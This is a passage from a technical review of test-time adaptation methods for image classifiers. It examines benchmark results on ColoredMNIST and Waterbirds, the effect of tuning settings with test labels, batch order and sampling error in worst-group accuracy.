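TTAB covers ten methods, seven of which have appeared already: new normalisation statistics alone, Tent, SAR, MEMO, NOTE, SHOT and T3A. CoTTA takes its pseudo-labels from several altered copies of each image and resets a few randomly chosen parameters after each batch. Conjugate PL also uses pseudo-labels. TTT, a form of test-time training, uses a source model that has also learned to recognise how far an image is rotated, and keeps training it on that task at test time. Zhao and colleagues trained all their source models on the rotation task so that TTT could share them. They also tried EATA's penalty on parameter drift, but only as an addition to other methods.

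The benchmark has two protocols, and both use the test labels:

- With resets, each batch starts from the source model. The method takes up to 50 steps (25 on large datasets), and the labels determine which of the resulting models to score.
- Without resets, the adapted model carries over to the next batch. The researchers search a grid of learning rates and step counts for the best result.

The paper reports error rates, which the table converts to accuracies. Where a cell has two figures, the first is with resets and the second without.

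| Method | ColoredMNIST, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 14.4 | 70.9 |
| New statistics only | 16.1 | 61.9 |
| Tent | 16.1 / 15.7 | 62.3 / 75.8 |
| SAR | 16.1 / 16.1 | 62.6 / 65.4 |
| Conjugate PL | 16.1 / 12.7 | 62.1 / 76.3 |
| SHOT | 17.0 / 10.3 | 70.6 / 73.0 |
| CoTTA | 27.4 / 13.0 | 68.3 / 74.5 |
| NOTE | 16.5 / 16.6 | 70.0 / 56.7 |
| MEMO | 15.1 | 65.7 |
| T3A | 11.9 | 77.7 |
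| TTT | 21.9 / 32.9 | 71.8 / 76.0 |

On ColoredMNIST, every method stayed far below the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing, even with help from the test labels. TTT came closest, with a gain of 18.5 points. Aligned digits make up only a tenth of the usual test set, so at least 8.5 points of that gain must come from conflicting digits.

The Waterbirds results are more mixed. Using new statistics alone lowered the worst group's score by 9.0 points. The scores before and after that change almost match the 70.87% and 61.78% that Chen, Du and colleagues reported, so the two experiments may share a source model and should probably count as one piece of evidence.

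More surprisingly, Tent with the best settings and no resets finished 13.9 points above new statistics alone and 4.9 points above the unadapted model. Chen, Du and colleagues, who mostly used default settings, got only 63.50% with Tent. Its gradient steps can therefore more than offset the loss from the new statistics, but only if someone finds the right learning rate and number of steps. Zhao and colleagues call this way of choosing them impractical.

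T3A has the highest score. None of its gain comes from the test labels, because it has no learning rate and the researchers set its one hyperparameter on validation data from the training distribution. However, T3A lowered accuracy on ColoredMNIST. It rebuilds the class prototypes from the model's confident predictions, so it may strengthen whichever feature already dominates, as self-training theory would predict.

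### Three pitfalls

Zhao and colleagues draw three warnings from the whole benchmark. One is that adaptation is very sensitive to its settings, which nobody can choose well without knowing the shift in advance. On small photographs with Gaussian noise, bad combinations of learning rate and step count cut accuracy by up to 59.2% for Tent and 64.4% for SHOT. As the number of steps per batch increased, SHOT's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 70.9%, then fell to 68.4%.

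Test labels do not fully solve this problem. When the researchers used them to pick the best model for each batch and carried that model forward to the next, accuracy improved for the first few batches but soon fell, because each batch started with a model that had overfit the earlier ones.

Results also depend on the source model. On corrupted photographs, models that were more accurate before adaptation were also more accurate after it. But training with heavy image alterations such as AugMix made the source models more robust and reduced the gain from adaptation.

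One of these experiments resembles the failure on Waterbirds, where the network represents the bird well but its last layer gives the background too much weight. Zhao and colleagues froze a good feature extractor and trained new last layers on data with skewed class shares. When the test data had the same skew, SHOT cut the error from 12.6% to 5.4%. When the test classes were balanced, the error was 76.1% before adaptation, 80.1% after Tent and 67.4% after SHOT. Good features were not enough for these methods to correct a badly skewed last layer. The comparison with Waterbirds is indirect because the skew was in the classes, not in a spurious attribute.

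No method handles every kind of shift. On average across four datasets with more commonly tested shifts, every method except MEMO and CoTTA without resets improved on the unadapted model. Those gains did not carry over reliably to spurious correlations or to changes in the class shares.

### Why test labels flatter a method

A researcher who can see the test scores can pick a tiny learning rate when adaptation does harm and a large one when it helps. A user without labels has to choose the rate beforehand and may end up with a model that adaptation has made worse.

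Picking the best score also overstates performance, because the top score is partly luck. Suppose ten settings are equally good, but their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. On average, the best of the ten will look about 2.7 points better than it really is. The bias is smaller in practice because real settings are tested on the same images, which makes their scores correlated, but it still grows with the number of settings tried.

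Liu and colleagues, who designed TACT, used test labels to choose the settings of every method they compared, citing the protocol from TTAB. All the methods had this advantage, though not necessarily to the same degree. The search for TACT covered 128 combinations of the number of altered copies and the number of directions to remove. Luck cannot plausibly explain TACT's 16-point gain on toxic comments, but its 0.36-point gain on ImageNet-V2 is smaller than the standard error of a score on those 10,000 images, which is about 0.48 points.

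Because Zhao and colleagues used the labels to estimate the best each method could do, a failure in their results is more informative than a success. SAR stayed below the unadapted model on Waterbirds even with the most favourable settings in the grid, which is strong evidence against using it there. Tent's result of 75.8% shows only that good settings exist for it.

Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tried choosing settings without test labels, using substitute measures of accuracy. These worked reasonably well in most cases, but the only strategies that worked consistently needed some supervision, either a few labelled test images or the data used for pretraining. Only one method, which resets the model at every step, remained robust to the choice of strategy.

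An alternative is to tune on one shift and test on another. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) proposes choosing all settings on a held-out set of image corruptions and keeping them for other datasets. This prevents tuning on the test set, but settings chosen on corruptions may not suit spurious correlations. DeYO's entropy filter slightly improved its average on ImageNet-C but lowered its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, so tuning on corrupted images would have favoured keeping the filter. Tuning on another dataset with a spurious correlation would probably work better.

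Waterbirds also has a labelled validation set, but it contains only 133 waterbirds on land. If accuracy on that group is 73%, the standard error is almost four percentage points, so small differences between settings would be hard to detect.

### The order and make-up of batches

If the Waterbirds test images arrive in random order, a batch of 64 has on average about 25 landbirds and seven waterbirds on each background. In practice, images may arrive in a very different order. For example, a camera beside a lake might record only water backgrounds for hours.

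The mix of images in a batch matters when batch normalisation uses the batch's own statistics. Suppose one channel is 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds, and another is 1 for water backgrounds and 0 for land backgrounds. Before the learned scale and shift, normalisation sets a channel to zero if it has the same value for every image in the batch. The bird channel therefore becomes zero in a batch of only waterbirds, just as it does in a batch of only landbirds.

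| Batch | Shape channel | Background channel |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes, both backgrounds | Differs by class | Differs by background |
| Both classes, one background | Differs by class | Zero |
| One class, both backgrounds | Zero | Differs by background |
| One group | Zero | Zero |

Batches with a single background could therefore help the minority groups, because the model can no longer use the background. Batches with a single class leave only the background to separate the images. With one group per batch, every image gets the same prediction. In a real network, the channels also vary within a group, and normalisation would magnify that variation instead of producing exact zeros.

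Experiments by Zhao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, show that skewed batches can greatly reduce accuracy with new statistics. In the most skewed streams, accuracy was 92.2% without adaptation and 22.2% with new statistics. In the least skewed of the three streams, the figures were 93.5% and 81.8%. On corrupted versions of the photographs, new statistics raised accuracy from 55.7% to 72.5% in the ordinary test but lowered it to 20.1% when similar images arrived together.

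MEMO with resets reached 99.9% accuracy on the most skewed streams, but the protocol, which uses test labels to select models, may explain much of that. If nearly all the images in a batch belong to one class, a model that predicts only that class will be almost perfectly accurate and will be selected.

Order could matter less for the gradient steps. In the two-feature bird classifier, aligned images change only the sum of the shape and background weights, and conflicting images change only their difference. If the classifier learns from one image at a time, the final weights are the same in any order. But the score includes predictions made during adaptation. The 642 waterbirds on land would fill about ten of the 91 test batches. If they came first, DeYO would classify them before most of its updates, and if they came last, they would benefit from whatever it had learned from landbirds on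 water.

With a batch of one, batch normalisation must estimate its statistics from the positions within a single image. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* tests single images and streams with skewed classes on ImageNet-C, using networks with group or layer normalisation. With single images and group normalisation, average accuracy was 30.6% without adaptation, 24.7% with Tent and 44.4% with DeYO. However, DeYO was unstable on images with fog, where it averaged 20.7% with a spread of 26.8 points between runs.

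Zhao and colleagues also used CIFAR and ImageNet-C for their ordered streams, and the main experiments on DualTTA used ImageNet-C. For ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds, the comparison between runs with and without resets is only a partial substitute, because it shows that earlier batches affect later predictions but does not vary the order of the batches. On Waterbirds, Tent's worst-group accuracy was 13.5 points higher without resets, and NOTE's was 13.3 points lower. A direct test would run the same images through the same source model in several orders, including one group at a time and a gradual change from mostly aligned to mostly conflicting images.

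### The DeYO scores two years later

DeYO's scores appeared in 2024. In 2026, Nguyen Phuong and colleagues reran DeYO and three of the entropy-based methods for their paper on DualTTA. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | ColoredMNIST, 2024 | ColoredMNIST, 2026 | Waterbirds, 2024 | Waterbirds, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 20.05 | 20.14 | 64.90 | 62.90 |
| Tent | 9.80 | 8.99 | 54.14 | 54.99 |
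| EATA | 17.98 | 17.59 | 52.38 | 52.18 |
| SAR | 12.36 | 11.82 | 53.41 | 53.59 |
| DeYO | 67.39 | 65.59 | 73.92 | 71.98 |
| DualTTA | – | 68.82 | – | 72.53 |

The rerun showed the same main pattern, with Tent, EATA and SAR below the unadapted model on both datasets and DeYO well above it. On Waterbirds, Tent's average accuracy rose from 81.81% to 83.63% in the rerun, while its worst-group accuracy fell by 7.9 points.

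DeYO's scores were 1.8 and 1.9 points lower in the rerun. This changes the ranking on Waterbirds, where DualTTA's 72.53% is higher than DeYO's rerun score but lower than its original 73.92%.

Both papers also overstate their gains in average accuracy. Nguyen Phuong and colleagues claim gains over DeYO of 4.54 points on ColoredMNIST and 1.37 on Waterbirds, but their table shows 4.14 and 1.27. The DeYO paper claims gains of 17.43 and 4.47 points over the second-best method, but those are its leads over EATA on ColoredMNIST and Tent on Waterbirds. The second-best methods by average accuracy are MEMO on ColoredMNIST and SENTRY on Waterbirds, which DeYO beats by 14.47 and 1.65 points.

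The reruns use the same types of network and the same batch size as the originals, so they are not fully independent evidence. Nguyen Phuong and colleagues ran their experiments three times but fixed the random seed at 2024, so the repeats cannot measure variation between seeds. Zhao and colleagues used three different seeds, and their standard deviations on Waterbirds were 0.4 points for Tent without resets, 2.9 for Conjugate PL and 6.3 for NOTE.

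### Sampling error in a group of 642 images

Even a method with no randomness has an uncertain score, because the test images are only a sample. For accuracy p on n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With 642 waterbirds on land and an accuracy of 73%, the standard error is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 642), or about 1.75 points. A 95% interval extends about 3.4 points either way. If we treat two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 2.5 points.

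| Waterbirds comparison, worst group | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted to Tent, 2024 | −10.8 | 2.7 |
| Unadapted to new statistics only, TTAB | −9.0 | 2.6 |
| Unadapted to DeYO, 2024 | +9.0 | 2.6 |
| Unadapted to T3A, TTAB | +6.8 | 2.4 |
| Unadapted to Tent with the best settings, TTAB | +4.9 | 2.5 |
| DeYO before and after dropping its entropy filter | +2.8 | 2.4 |
| DeYO, 2024 to 2026 | −1.9 | 2.5 |
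| DeYO to DualTTA, 2026 | +0.55 | 2.5 |

The first four gaps are clearly larger than sampling error would explain. Tent's gain with the best settings is borderline, even before accounting for the use of test labels to choose those settings. The remaining gaps are too small to interpret.

On ColoredMNIST, whether DualTTA's 3.23-point lead over DeYO is large relative to sampling error depends on which group is the worst. If the test set has 10,000 digits and 90% of them conflict, each conflicting group has about 4,500 images and each aligned group about 500. The lead is then more than three standard errors if the worst group is a conflicting one, but only about one if it is an aligned one.

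A paired comparison would be more precise because both models classify the same images. It counts only the images that exactly one of them gets right. On Waterbirds, DeYO's 9-point gain is about 58 birds. If DeYO corrected 79 mistakes and introduced 21 new ones, the standard error of the gain would be 1.5 points instead of 2.6.

A paired test would not make DualTTA's lead on Waterbirds statistically significant, because the lead is at most four birds. Even if the two methods disagreed on only those four and DualTTA was right every time, a four-to-nothing split in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight. The test would also not account for the effect of using a different source model, which could change the result by much more.

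### What a convincing test would report

- The accuracy of all four groups before and after adaptation, with the number of images in each, and the counts needed for a paired comparison.
- Settings fixed before anyone sees the test scores, preferably chosen on a different dataset with a spurious correlation, along with the number of settings tried.
- A run with new normalisation statistics but no gradient steps, to separate the effects of the two changes.
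- Several source models, including one already trained for worst-group accuracy, and several seeds for each. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* also recommends testing on robust models, because a method is more useful if it can improve the best model available.
- Several batch sizes and orders, and several shares of conflicting images.
- More images of the minority groups. Waterbirds is a set of composites, so researchers could paste all 1,284 test waterbirds onto land, which would cut the standard error for that group from 1.75 points to about 1.2. Showing each bird on both backgrounds would also measure directly how often the background changes the prediction.
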